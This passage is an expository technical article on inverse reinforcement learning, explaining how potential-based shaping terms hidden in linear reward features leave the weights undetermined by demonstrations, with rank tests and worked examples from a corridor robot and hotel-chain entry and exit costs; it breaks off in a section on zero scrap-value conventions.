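# Potential-based shaping terms inside linear reward features: when demonstrations cannot fix the weights

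## Reward weights, demonstrations and potential-based shaping

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, typically a log of what an expert did. The reward is a number that scores each step the agent takes, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with it and searches for the behaviour that collects the most. The expert may be a helicopter pilot whose skill an engineer wants to transfer to a machine, or a worker whose choices between job offers interest a labour economist. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives both examples and proves that a standard IRL model is the same as the econometricians' model of "dynamic discrete choice". In both fields the log records states, actions and next states, but not rewards.

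More than one reward usually fits the demonstrations. As Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people can do the same thing for different reasons. More data of the same kind cannot always distinguish those reasons. Potential-based shaping describes part of this ambiguity exactly. It causes particular trouble when an analyst assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features and wants to know the weights.

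### Decision problems and linear rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a,s') and a discount factor γ. A small example is a robot vacuum cleaner with two states, *dock* and *floor*, and two actions, *stay* and *move*, which always succeed. A policy, such as "always stay", gives the probability of each action in each state.

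The return of a trajectory (one run through the states) is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward of the first step and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. An optimal policy maximises the expected return.

A linear reward has the form r = w·f = w₁f₁ + … + w_d f_d. The analyst picks the features f, which are measurable properties of a step, and IRL must infer the weights w. The feature span is the set of rewards that some w can produce. For example, the vacuum cleaner could have three features that equal 1 when a step begins on the floor, when the robot leaves the dock, and when it returns, respectively. The weights (2, −1, −1) then give 2 for a step of cleaning and subtract 1 for a move in either direction. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse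 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives two reasons for restricting rewards in this way: a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to pin down, and each recovered weight is easier to interpret because it belongs to a specific feature.

The feature expectation μ(π) of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of each feature when the agent follows π. If the robot leaves the dock immediately and never returns, it spends 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted steps on the floor and leaves once, so μ = (9, 1, 0). Because the reward is linear, the expected return is w·μ(π), here 2·9 − 1 = 17. If the robot stays on the dock forever, μ = (0, 0, 0) and the return is 0.

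Real demonstrators rarely take the best action every time, and many IRL methods therefore assume a soft-optimal policy. This policy maximises the expected return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call it the maximal causal entropy policy and write it with a parameter β, the inverse temperature, which sets how sharply the agent favours better actions:

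π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) = E[r(s,a,s') + γV(s')] and V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the soft value of taking action a in state s and behaving soft-optimally afterwards. Every action has positive probability, and the probabilities reflect how much better one action is than another. At each step with β = 1, the robot on the dock leaves with probability about 83%, and the robot on the floor stays with probability about 97%.

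### The shaping theorem

People who train agents often add extra rewards as hints. A careless hint can change which behaviour is best: if an agent gets a bonus for every step towards a goal and no penalty for steps away from it, circling may beat arriving. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one kind of hint is always safe. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called a potential, and add to the reward the shaping term

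γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any reward and any dynamics. The course notes *Reward Shaping* describe the 1999 theorem as re-establishing an earlier result and discuss related work by Porteus from 1975.

The proof takes a few lines, and Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, set it out for both finite and infinite trajectories. Add up the discounted shaping terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

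[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The discounted shaping terms γ^t(γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) telescope when summed along a trajectory, because the γΦ(s₁) in the first term cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on. After T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For tasks that end at a terminal state, Skalse and colleagues set the potential there to zero, which removes the γ^T Φ(s_T) term in that case too.

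The simplest example of potential-based shaping is adding a constant to the reward at every step of an endless task. With γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 1 per step is the shaping term for a potential Φ that equals −10 in every state, because 0.9·(−10) + 10 = 1.

For the vacuum cleaner, let Φ be 0 on the dock and 10 on the floor. The table shows what happens to each step.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
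|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the dock | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| Stay on the floor | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Return to the dock | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Leaving at once and staying out still returns 8 + 9·1 = 17. From the floor, staying out returns 20 under the original reward and 10 under the shaped one, while going back to the dock for good returns 1 under the original and −9 under the shaped one. Shaping lowers both returns by Φ(floor) = 10, so the gap between them is 19 under either reward.

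The 1999 paper also proved that, conversely, if nothing is known about the dynamics, shaping terms are the only additive changes that preserve the optimal policies in general. In outline, suppose that adding F to any reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. When the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so every policy must remain optimal after F is added. F therefore has the same discounted total, C(s), along every route the agent could choose from a given state s. Taking one step gives C(s) = F(s,a,s') + γC(s'), which rearranges to F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with Φ = −C, so F is a shaping term.

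The original theorem assumed that the designer knows so little about the dynamics that any state might follow any other. Jenner and colleagues require only that, whenever two different next states are possible from a state, two different actions can lead to them. A designer who knows that an agent moves on a grid, and is unsure only where the walls are, can rule out jumps between distant squares. This breaks the original assumption, but the weaker condition can still hold.

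In IRL, the analyst usually knows or estimates the dynamics. When the dynamics and the original reward are both fixed, many reward changes other than potential-based shaping also preserve the optimal policy, so the converse should not be read as ruling them out. For example, the robot goes out and stays out at any moving cost from 0 up to just under 18.

### What it means to explain the demonstrations equally well

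Even with enough data to know the demonstrator's policy exactly in every state the demonstrator visits, two rewards can explain that policy equally well. "Equally well" can have different meanings here, some much stronger than others.

*Same optimal actions.* The two rewards make the same actions optimal in every state. This requirement is weak. In the moving cost example, an observer who sees only a perfect robot learns that leaving the dock is better than staying, but not by how much. Applying the theorem above from each state shows that shaping meets the requirement.

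*Same soft-optimal action probabilities.* Rewards that pass this test fit noisy demonstrations equally well. Kang proves that shaping passes it too, writing the discount factor as β and the shaping term with the opposite sign. In the notation used above, adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward turns the soft value Q(s,a) into Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Substituting this into the equation for Q confirms it, because the next state's discounted soft value γV(s') falls by γΦ(s'), which cancels the +γΦ(s') in the new reward and leaves −Φ(s). The shift is the same for every action in a state, so it multiplies every exp(βQ(s,a)) there by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The shaped robot leaves the dock 83% of the time, as before.

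Shaping adds the same constant, −E[Φ(s₀)], to every policy's expected return, so the difference in expected return between any two policies is the same with or without shaping.

If two rewards agree on return differences from every starting state, they also agree on optimal actions and soft-optimal probabilities. Identical differences give identical rankings, so the optimal actions are the same. The entropy bonus does not depend on the reward, so the soft-optimal policy is the same too. In a fixed environment with a known β, agreement on soft-optimal probabilities also implies agreement on return differences, because, as Skalse and colleagues show, those probabilities determine the reward up to shaping and changes that do not affect the expected reward of any action. Agreement on optimal actions alone implies neither of the others.

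### Rescaling and ties

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policies, but unlike shaping, it changes the action probabilities of a soft-optimal policy and the differences in return between policies. Doubling the robot's weights to (4, −2, −2) doubles the gap between cleaning for ever and never leaving the dock from 17 to 34, and at β = 1 it raises the probability of leaving the dock from 83% to about 97%. Soft-optimal demonstrations can therefore determine the scale of the reward if β is known. If β is unknown, doubling the reward and halving β gives the same predicted behaviour, so only the product of β and the weights can be recovered.

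If all the weights are zero, every policy ties with a return of zero, so any demonstration counts as optimal. Ties can also be less extreme. At a moving cost of exactly 18, leaving the dock and staying there give the robot the same return, so a log in which it always leaves is consistent with that cost. Soft-optimal demonstrations remove these cases, since under a zero reward the two actions would be equally likely, and the split in the log is 83 to 17. Rescaling and ties can arise with any features, whereas the problem with shaping depends on which features the analyst chose.

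### From rewards to weights

The shaped reward in the table is also a weighted sum of the robot's three features, with weights (1, 8, −10) instead of the original (2, −1, −1). The difference, u = (−1, 9, −9), is a shaping direction, meaning a non-zero weight vector for which u·f is a shaping term. Adding any multiple of u to the weights w changes every policy's return by the same constant, so w and w + cu explain the demonstrations equally well for every number c, in all the senses above. For example, c = 1/2 gives the weights (1.5, 3.5, −5.5), which explain any log of this robot as well as the original weights do.

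Analysts often read such estimated weights as preferences and apply them in new settings. Kang's marketing analyst, for instance, wants to know customers' preferences in order to predict their response to a new offer. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred preferences must match the true ones if the aim is to understand the agent, but need not if the aim is only to imitate it. Here one set of weights gives a penalty of 1 for leaving the dock and another gives a reward of 8, so a forecast of what the robot would do if that weight doubled depends on which set the fitting method happened to return.

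The analyst could have prevented this by using a single feature for moves in either direction, which would have given leaving and returning the same weight. The shaped reward needs a weight of 8 on leaving and −10 on returning, so that feature could not have represented it. For this robot, it could not have represented the reward produced by any other nonzero shaping term either.

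## When a feature set contains a shaping term, and how to test for it

An analyst can include a shaping term in a feature set without intending to. For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, and a move into the wall at either end leaves it on the same square. The analyst picks three sensible features: the agent's position x, its progress x' − x, and its effort, which is 1 for an attempted move and 0 for staying.

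With Φ = x and γ = 0.9, the shaping term is 0.9x' − x = −0.1x + 0.9(x' − x). This is a weighted sum of position and progress, so u = (−0.1, 0.9, 0) is a shaping direction. Adding 10u to the weights (1, 0, −c), where c is the penalty on effort, gives (0, 9, −c). The original weights reward being far to the right, while the new ones reward moving right regardless of position. An agent behaves identically from every square under either set of weights, so a log of any length fits both equally well.

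The table leaves out effort, which costs the same under both sets of weights.

| Step | Weight 1 on position | Weight 9 on progress | Difference | 10(0.9x' − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right, from 2 to 3 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Stay on 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Move left, from 2 to 1 | 2 | −9 | −11 | −11 |
| Push against the wall on 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The weights are ambiguous because the set contains both position and progress. If the analyst drops either one, no combination of the two remaining features is a shaping term, and soft-optimal demonstrations fix the weights. The analyst can easily spot such a combination by eye in a set of three features, but needs a test in a set of thirty.

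### One free number per state

The test starts from a description of every reward that fits a given policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and for any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal and has v as its soft value function:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a].

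Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal policy and solving for the reward gives the expression above with v = V. The theorem adds that v can be any function of the state. Substituting the formula into the equation for the soft value confirms that v solves it, and Cao and colleagues then rule out any other solution by looking at the gap between the true soft value and v in each state. The equation implies that the smallest gap is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative, and that the largest gap is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. The gap is therefore zero in every state.

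Counting gives the same answer. The corridor has 5 squares and 3 actions, so a reward consists of 15 numbers. The policy gives two independent probabilities per square, because the three must sum to 1, for a total of 10. This leaves five degrees of freedom in the reward, one per square.

Take two rewards in this family, built from v₁ and v₂. Both have the same policy, so subtracting one from the other cancels the logarithms and leaves the expected shaping term for Φ = v₁ − v₂. Kang credits this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues, and adds that an analyst who wants to narrow down the reward further must either restrict its form or fix the potential by a convention.

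A feature set restricts the form of the reward. Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features helps with fitting but does not change the problem much, which is right if the features can represent any reward. Three features cannot represent most of the 15-number rewards in the corridor, so most of the family falls outside the feature span. The weights are ambiguous only to the extent that part of the family lies inside it.

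### Counting the shaping directions

Three matrices are enough to measure the overlap. Each has one row for every pair of a state and an action.

- F has one column per feature and holds the feature values. If a feature depends on the next state, its entry is the average over next states.
- E has one column per state and repeats each state's row once for every action, so that EΦ lists Φ(s).
- P holds the transition probabilities, so that PΦ lists E[Φ(s')|s,a].

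The expected shaping term for Φ is then γPΦ − EΦ. As Φ varies, these terms make up the column space of E − γP, whose columns are independent whenever γ is below 1. If (E − γP)Φ = 0, then Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s')|s,a] for every state s and action a. At the state where |Φ| is largest, this implies that |Φ| is at most γ times itself, so Φ is zero. The shaping terms therefore form a space of dimension |S|, the number of states.

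The feature span is the column space of F, whose dimension is rank F. The dimension of the intersection of two subspaces is the sum of their dimensions minus the dimension of the space they span together, and here the columns of F and of E − γP side by side span that joint space. This gives

number of shaping directions = rank F + |S| − rank[F | E − γP].

For the corridor, the ranks are 3 and 7 and there are 5 states, so the number is 3 + 5 − 7 = 1. For the vacuum cleaner with separate features for leaving and returning, it is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. With a single feature for moves in either direction, it is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, which agrees with the earlier finding that merging the features rules out a shaping term.

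The matrix [F | E − γP] has |S||A| rows, where |A| is the number of actions, so its rank is at most |S||A|. With more than |S|(|A| − 1) independent features, some combination of them must therefore be a shaping term. This limit is also the number of independent probabilities in the policy. It is 2 for the vacuum cleaner, so some combination of its three features had to be a shaping term. It is 10 for the corridor, so a different choice of three features could have avoided the problem.

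The formula counts only the weight directions that change the reward. If F has redundant columns, there are another d − rank F directions, where d is the number of features, that change the weights without changing the expected reward of any action. Duplicate features cause this, as does a feature whose expected value is zero for every action, such as one set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss after each step.

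### Finding the weights and the potential

The rank gives the number of shaping directions but not the directions themselves. To find them, the analyst solves

[F | E − γP] (u, Φ) = 0,

where (u, Φ) stacks the weight vector on top of the potential. Written out, the equation is Fu = γPΦ − EΦ, so every solution consists of a weight vector and the potential that explains it. Standard software returns a basis for the solutions, usually through a singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix in terms of perpendicular directions and a stretching factor (the singular value) for each. The solutions are the directions with a singular value of zero. For the corridor there is one, up to scale: u = (−0.1, 0.9, 0) with Φ = (0, 1, 2, 3, 4).

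The potential also helps the analyst interpret the ambiguity. Here the potential is the position itself, which points to position and progress as the two conflicting features. In a larger problem, it might be the agent's stock of fuel or its distance from home.

The procedure needs only the features, the dynamics and the discount factor, so the analyst can run it before collecting demonstrations. If the demonstrator cannot reach some states, the analyst should delete the rows for those states, which can only add solutions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the rank condition to two experts, a case covered in a later section.

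As the previous section showed for an endless task, a constant reward is a shaping term whose potential is the same in every state. If the features can produce a constant, the count therefore includes at least one direction that only shifts the reward by the same amount everywhere. This can happen without a column of ones. For example, indicators for "left half of the corridor" and "right half" sum to 1 on every step, and so do indicators for each action. An analyst who does not care about the level of the reward can subtract 1 from the count in such cases. The weights can still vary along that direction, so the analyst can interpret only the difference between the "left half" and "right half" weights, not either weight alone.

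If a task ends in a terminal state where every feature is zero, the terminal state's own row forces its potential to be zero. A reward of 1 for every step before the end then encourages the agent to take longer, so it is not a shaping term if the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts. The analyst should keep the terminal state in the matrices, or the test will find a constant shaping direction that does not exist.

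### Progress and commanded moves

In the corridor, the combination of features equals 0.9x' − x on every conceivable transition, including jumps from square 0 to square 3 that the corridor does not allow. This is transition-level shaping, which follows from algebra and does not depend on the dynamics.

Suppose the log records the agent's commands, and the analyst replaces progress with the commanded move m, which is −1 for left, 0 for stay and +1 for right. Away from the walls, m equals x' − x, so −0.1x + 0.9m is still the shaping term for Φ = x there, but not at the right-hand wall. When the agent pushes right on square 4, the weighted features sum to −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5, whereas the shaping term is 0.9·4 − 4 = −0.4. No other nonzero weights give a shaping term on every transition, and the rank formula now gives 3 + 5 − 8 = 0.

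The behaviour changes too. Under the weights (1, 0, −c), an agent on square 4 has no reason to push, so it doesn't. With a weight of 9 on the commanded move, it collects 9 − c for every push into the wall, so if c is below 9 it does best to push forever. Demonstrations that include the last square can therefore distinguish the two sets of weights.

The direction of the ambiguity also depends on the dynamics. In a corridor without walls where a commanded move succeeds 80% of the time, the expected progress is 0.8m, and the shaping direction is (−0.1, 0.72, 0) instead of (−0.1, 0.9, 0). This is expected shaping, meaning that the equality holds after averaging over next states, in one environment.

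Cao and colleagues observe that, in a fixed environment, averaging a reward over next states loses no information relevant to behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that this misses the additional structure of a reward that may depend on the next state. Both points are correct. The averaged matrix is the right one for testing whether a given set of demonstrations can fix the weights, but it cannot show whether the ambiguity would remain if the dynamics changed. An ambiguous direction that exists at the transition level survives any change of dynamics, while one that appears only after averaging may not.

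To separate the two, the analyst can run the same procedure with one row for each transition (s, a, s') instead of one for each state and action. Each row holds the feature values on that transition and, in the potential's columns, +1 for s and −γ for s'. With a row for every conceivable transition, the solutions are the transition-level directions. Jenner and colleagues define rewards only on a list of allowed transitions, which records what the designer knows about the environment. Using one row for each transition on that list gives the directions that hold in every environment compatible with it. In a corridor known to have no walls and no slips, the commanded move produces a shaping direction, but it no longer does once the list allows a blocked move.

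Even when the count is zero, the weights can be hard to recover in practice. If the corridor is long and the demonstrations start 50 squares from the nearest wall, the commanded move still gives a count of zero. But the discount factor shrinks anything that happens at the wall to 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of its undiscounted value, so the two sets of weights predict almost the same behaviour near the start. The exact rank includes this difference even though no one could detect it from a realistic log. The analyst should therefore check for small singular values as well as zero ones. Cao and colleagues give a similar warning about the equations they solve for demonstrations from two environments. The policy and dynamics are estimates, so the solution is stable only if no relevant singular value is too small compared with the largest.

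### Removing the shaping terms first

The same count comes out of a different calculation, which takes each feature and strips out whatever part of it is shaping. Choose any reference policy and keep it fixed. For a reward r, let V_r(s) be the expected discounted total of r when the agent starts in s and follows the reference policy. Then define

C(r)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V_r(s')|s,a] − V_r(s).

C is linear in r because the reference policy does not change with r. If r is the shaping term for Φ, the sum defining V_r telescopes to −Φ, so C(r) is zero. Conversely, if C(r) is zero, then r is the shaping term for −V_r. So C(r) is zero exactly when r is a shaping term, and the number of linearly independent shaping directions in the span of F's columns is rank F − rank C(F), where C(F) is F with C applied to each column.

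In the corridor, the easiest reference policy is to stay put for ever. The position feature then has V = 10x, since x + 0.9x + 0.81x + … = 10x, and

C(position) = x + 9x' − 10x = 9(x' − x).

Progress and effort are both zero for an agent that stays, so C leaves them unchanged. Applying C to the three features gives 9(x' − x), x' − x and effort. C(position) is nine times progress, so the rank drops from 3 to 2. If the commanded move m replaces progress, the rank stays at 3, because C(position) is still 9(x' − x), which differs from 9m at the walls.

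Researchers use maps of this sort to compare rewards. Two rewards can look quite different and still differ only by shaping, so a useful distance between them should ignore shaping. Jenner and colleagues describe a rule that picks one representative from each class of shaping-equivalent rewards, based on a discounted counterpart of divergence in vector calculus. They cite work by Gleave and colleagues (2021) on distances that shaping does not affect. Any linear map that removes all shaping terms and nothing else will work for testing a feature set, with whichever reference policy makes V easiest to compute.

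This version is convenient when there are too many states to list. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study linear rewards in finite-horizon tasks whose states and actions may be continuous. They use the Hessian of the IRL loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights, which has one row and column per feature regardless of the number of states. Two weight vectors produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when their difference is in the kernel of the Hessian, meaning the Hessian maps it to zero. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian is the expected sum, over the steps of a trajectory, of the products of the stripped features C(f), with the current soft-optimal policy as the reference policy.

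Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the kernel is the same at every weight vector, so the analyst can compute it at whichever weights are convenient. Zero weights are convenient because the soft-optimal policy then picks actions uniformly at random and needs no planning. The analyst simulates a random agent, estimates C for each feature and looks for directions in which the Hessian is close to zero. The Hessian weights each step by how often the agent takes it, so a wall that the agent almost never reaches contributes almost nothing. It is therefore a better guide than the plain rank to what can be learned from a similar agent's log, although a random agent may visit quite different places from the expert.

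A common but less reliable shortcut is to compare each action with a reference action in the same state. *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the documentation for EconIRL, a software package that estimates rewards from behaviour, recommends this test. The analyst subtracts the features of the reference action from those of every other action and checks whether the resulting matrix has full column rank. The documentation calls this sufficient but not necessary for recovering the weights. It assumes that earlier steps have already recovered the differences in reward between actions, and without that assumption full rank does not guarantee that the weights can be recovered. Suppose the analyst's only feature is a designer's hint, 0.9x' − x. Compared with staying, a move changes it by 0.9(x' − x), which is not zero, so the single column has full rank. But the feature is a shaping term,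 so its weight has no effect on behaviour. The shortcut is sound if the model also fixes the reward of the reference action in every state, for example at zero, because the only shaping term that is zero for one action in every state is zero everywhere.

The shortcut can also give a false positive. Features that depend only on the state have the same value for every action, yet demonstrations can sometimes fix their weights because actions lead to different future states. A later section covers this case.

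### When the dynamics are linear in the features

In a linear MDP, the test reduces to a question about the potential alone. The features there describe the dynamics as well as the reward, because the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of the features, P(s'|s,a) = f(s,a)·μ(s'), where μ(s') is a vector of weights for that next state. Theorists use this assumption to handle large state spaces.

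For any potential Φ, the expected next potential is

E[Φ(s')|s,a] = Σ f(s,a)·μ(s')Φ(s') = f(s,a)·(Σ μ(s')Φ(s')),

with both sums over next states. This is a weighted sum of the features, so it lies in the feature span whatever Φ is. The shaping term is γ times this quantity minus Φ(s). The span therefore contains the shaping term of Φ exactly when it contains Φ itself, treated as a feature that takes the same value for every action. To count the shaping directions in a linear MDP, the analyst only has to count the independent functions of the state that the features can produce.

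The feature set always contains at least one shaping direction, the constant. The probabilities of all next states sum to 1, so combining the features with the weights Σ μ(s') gives 1 for every state and action. Sometimes the constant is the only shaping direction. For example, suppose a traveller chooses among bus lines, and each line leads to its own mix of towns wherever the traveller boards. One indicator feature per line describes these dynamics exactly. Any combination of the indicators depends only on the line, so it can be a function of the town alone only if it is constant. Demonstrations then determine the traveller's reward for each line up to one common constant. If there is instead a separate feature for every state-action pair, the span contains every function of the state. There are then |S| shaping directions, which is the full family in the theorem of Cao and colleagues.

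A narrow feature span can also leave too few rewards that explain the demonstrations. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) considers an expert who acts optimally without noise. If no hyperplane separates the features of the actions the expert takes from those of the actions the expert passes over at any stage of the task, the zero reward is the only linear reward that explains the expert. With soft-optimal demonstrations, even the zero reward can fail, because it predicts uniformly random actions. If no weights reproduce the observed action probabilities, no reward in the span is consistent with the demonstrations. Counting shaping directions doesn't detect this problem, because the count only describes how far the weights can move once some weights fit.

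### Tasks with a fixed number of steps

The calculations with F, E and P assumed a task that never ends. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel et al., 2024) gives the version for a horizon of T steps and a reward that does not change over time. A soft-optimal agent with a deadline behaves differently as the deadline approaches, so it has a separate value function for each step. A change to the reward leaves its behaviour unchanged if there are functions V₀, …, V_T, with V_T = 0, such that the change equals V_t(s) − γE[V_{t+1}(s')|s,a] at every step t. The same reward change has to satisfy all T conditions, which is much harder than satisfying one.

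The condition is strictest at the last step, where the change must equal V_{T−1}(s) and so cannot depend on the action. The corridor's shaping direction fails this test because on square 2 it gives 0.7 for moving right and −0.2 for staying. It also affects the comparison of returns, because with a finite horizon the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish and the agent controls where it finishes. With T = 15, the weights on progress, (0, 9, −c), favour finishing on square 4 over finishing on square 0 by about 8.2 more than the weights on position, (1, 0, −c), do. With T = 50 the gap is only about 0.2, so a distant deadline still separates the two in theory but is hardly any help in practice.

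Shehab and colleagues first describe all the rewards equivalent to a given one when the reward may be any function of state and action. To add features, they intersect that set with the column space of F, as above. They note that if the features cannot produce a constant, the intersection may contain a single reward, and the demonstrations then fix the reward completely, including its level. This is impossible when rewards are unrestricted, because adding a constant never changes behaviour over a fixed number of steps. The analyst can use the null-space procedure to find any directions that remain undetermined, with one block of rows and a separate potential for each step.

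Shehab and colleagues test the condition on unrestricted rewards in a grid world. The grid has 5 by 5 cells and the agent has four actions, so the reward has 100 values. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves at random to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The horizon is 15 steps, and the agent always begins in the same cell. Whichever starting cell they choose, they find that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that preserves the policy. The demonstrations therefore fix all 100 values up to one constant, even without features. This is no longer true when they remove the chance of staying in the same cell.

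Suppose a grid is coloured like a chessboard and the agent can never stay put, so every step changes the colour of its cell. From a given starting cell, it then visits black cells at the same times under every policy, and a bonus for standing on black adds the same amount to every policy's return. On an endless task with γ = 0.9, the feature "standing on a black cell" is a shaping term, with a potential of about −5.26 on black cells and −4.74 on white ones. If the agent can stay put even occasionally, the times at which it visits black cells are no longer fixed. Cao and colleagues use the same idea to prove that, over a finite horizon, a reward is not identifiable if the states fall into groups that the agent must visit in a fixed rotation.

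An analyst may not know the right features in advance. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) addresses this case for rewards that change over time. At each step the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the weights change from step to step, and both the features and the weights are unknown. Because a different potential can be used at every step without changing the policy, more rewards fit the same policy than when the reward is fixed. The method looks for a reward that reproduces the policy with as few features as possible. It does this by placing the rewards for all the steps side by side in a matrix and minimising the matrix's rank. Exact rank minimisation is hard, so the method instead minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which is a convex problem.

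In their experiment, an agent in a windy 5 by 5 grid has two goals, being at home and being at a water source, and the strength of each drifts over 50 steps. The method recovered the two features more cleanly than an earlier method for changing rewards, but the earlier method scaled badly and so ran on far fewer demonstrations. They then moved the agent to grids with new obstacles and computed the log-likelihood of the truly optimal agent's trajectories under each learned reward's policy, where higher is better. In the grid with blocked passages, the true reward scored −1.2495, the recovered reward −1.2516, and the two competing methods −1.3236 and −1.3546. Copying the old policy without any reward scored −1.2851.

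Preferring explanations with fewer features provides no evidence about the agent. In the endless corridor, position and progress need one feature each, so the number of features doesn't distinguish them. These methods also need a lot of data, because they work from the logarithms of the action probabilities, and small errors in those logarithms disturb the structure the methods look for. In a companion experiment on rewards that switch a few times, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay needed 8 million trajectories to find all five switches reliably, and with 200,000 they found about one.

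Even a perfect fit does not determine the features uniquely, because a change of basis fits equally well. For example, if two features reproduce the rewards, their sum and difference do too, with different weights. To compare their results with the truth, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay rotated the learned features towards the true ones and rescaled the weights, which is possible only in a simulation where the true features are known.

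## Feature sets in use that contain shaping terms: entry and exit costs, quadratic costs

Economists who infer firms' costs from their decisions, and engineers who infer the cost function behind a controller, have both unintentionally included a shaping term in their feature sets. The economists' features mark the years in which a firm opens, runs or closes a business. The engineers' features are squares and products of quantities such as position and velocity.

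### The costs of entering and leaving a market

Suppose a hotel chain decides each year whether to operate in a certain town. The state s is 1 if the chain operated there last year (an incumbent) and 0 otherwise. The action a is 1 if the chain operates this year and 0 otherwise, so next year's state s' equals a. An operating hotel earns a variable profit, which is revenue minus the costs that change with the number of guests. Economists can often estimate this profit from prices and quantities. Three amounts remain unknown: a fixed cost FC for each year of operation, an entry cost EC for opening, and a scrap value SV that the chain receives when it closes, for instance by selling the building.

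Each amount is the weight on a feature that marks the years when that amount applies. The table leaves out variable profit. Its last column gives the shaping term for a potential Φ that equals κ for an incumbent and 0 for a firm outside the market.

| Decision | Payoff | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Open | −FC − EC | γκ |
| Keep operating | −FC | −(1−γ)κ |
| Close | SV | −κ |

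Adding the last two columns gives payoffs of the same form, with FC + (1−γ)κ as the fixed cost, EC − κ as the entry cost and SV − κ as the scrap value. The costs (FC, EC, SV) and (FC + (1−γ)κ, EC − κ, SV − κ) therefore lead to the same choices for every κ. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 8, the costs (1, 10, 8) become (1.8, 2, 0). A chain that opens, operates for two years and then closes pays a discounted total of 11 + 0.9 − 0.81·8 = 5.42 under the first set and 3.8 + 0.9·1.8 = 5.42 under the second.

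The two sets correspond to buying and renting premises. With (1, 10, 8), the chain buys the premises and gets 8 back when it leaves. With (1.8, 2, 0), it rents them for 0.8 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, this rent, paid in advance, exactly compensates the owner for having 8 tied up, because 8 − 0.9·8 = 0.8. We cannot tell from a log of openings and closings whether a chain buys or rents.

The rank test finds only this direction, because a firm that stays out earns exactly zero, so the potential outside the market must also be zero. The equality involves only this year's and next year's incumbency, so it holds on every transition and is therefore transition-level shaping.

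Economists encountered the general problem in models of "dynamic discrete choice", in which a firm or person repeatedly picks from a short list of options. Each option also carries a payoff shock that only the decision-maker sees, which under the usual assumptions makes the choices soft-optimal, as in Kang's equivalence result. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, trace the ambiguity to Rust (1994) as well as to Magnac and Thesmar. Economists state it in terms of payoffs instead of potentials: if the analyst assigns any payoffs to a reference action, one number per state, the choice probabilities and the dynamics determine the payoffs of every other action. In the hotel chain example, the reference action can be staying out or closing, which pays 0 to an outsider and SV to an incumbent. Once the analyst assigns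 a value to SV, the other two costs follow.

### The convention of a zero scrap value

Applied economists rarely have data on scrap values and usually set them to zero. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, list eight applications that do this, including one by each of them, and four others that set the fixed cost to zero instead. Papers in both groups often call the choice a normalisation, which suggests that it doesn't affect the results.

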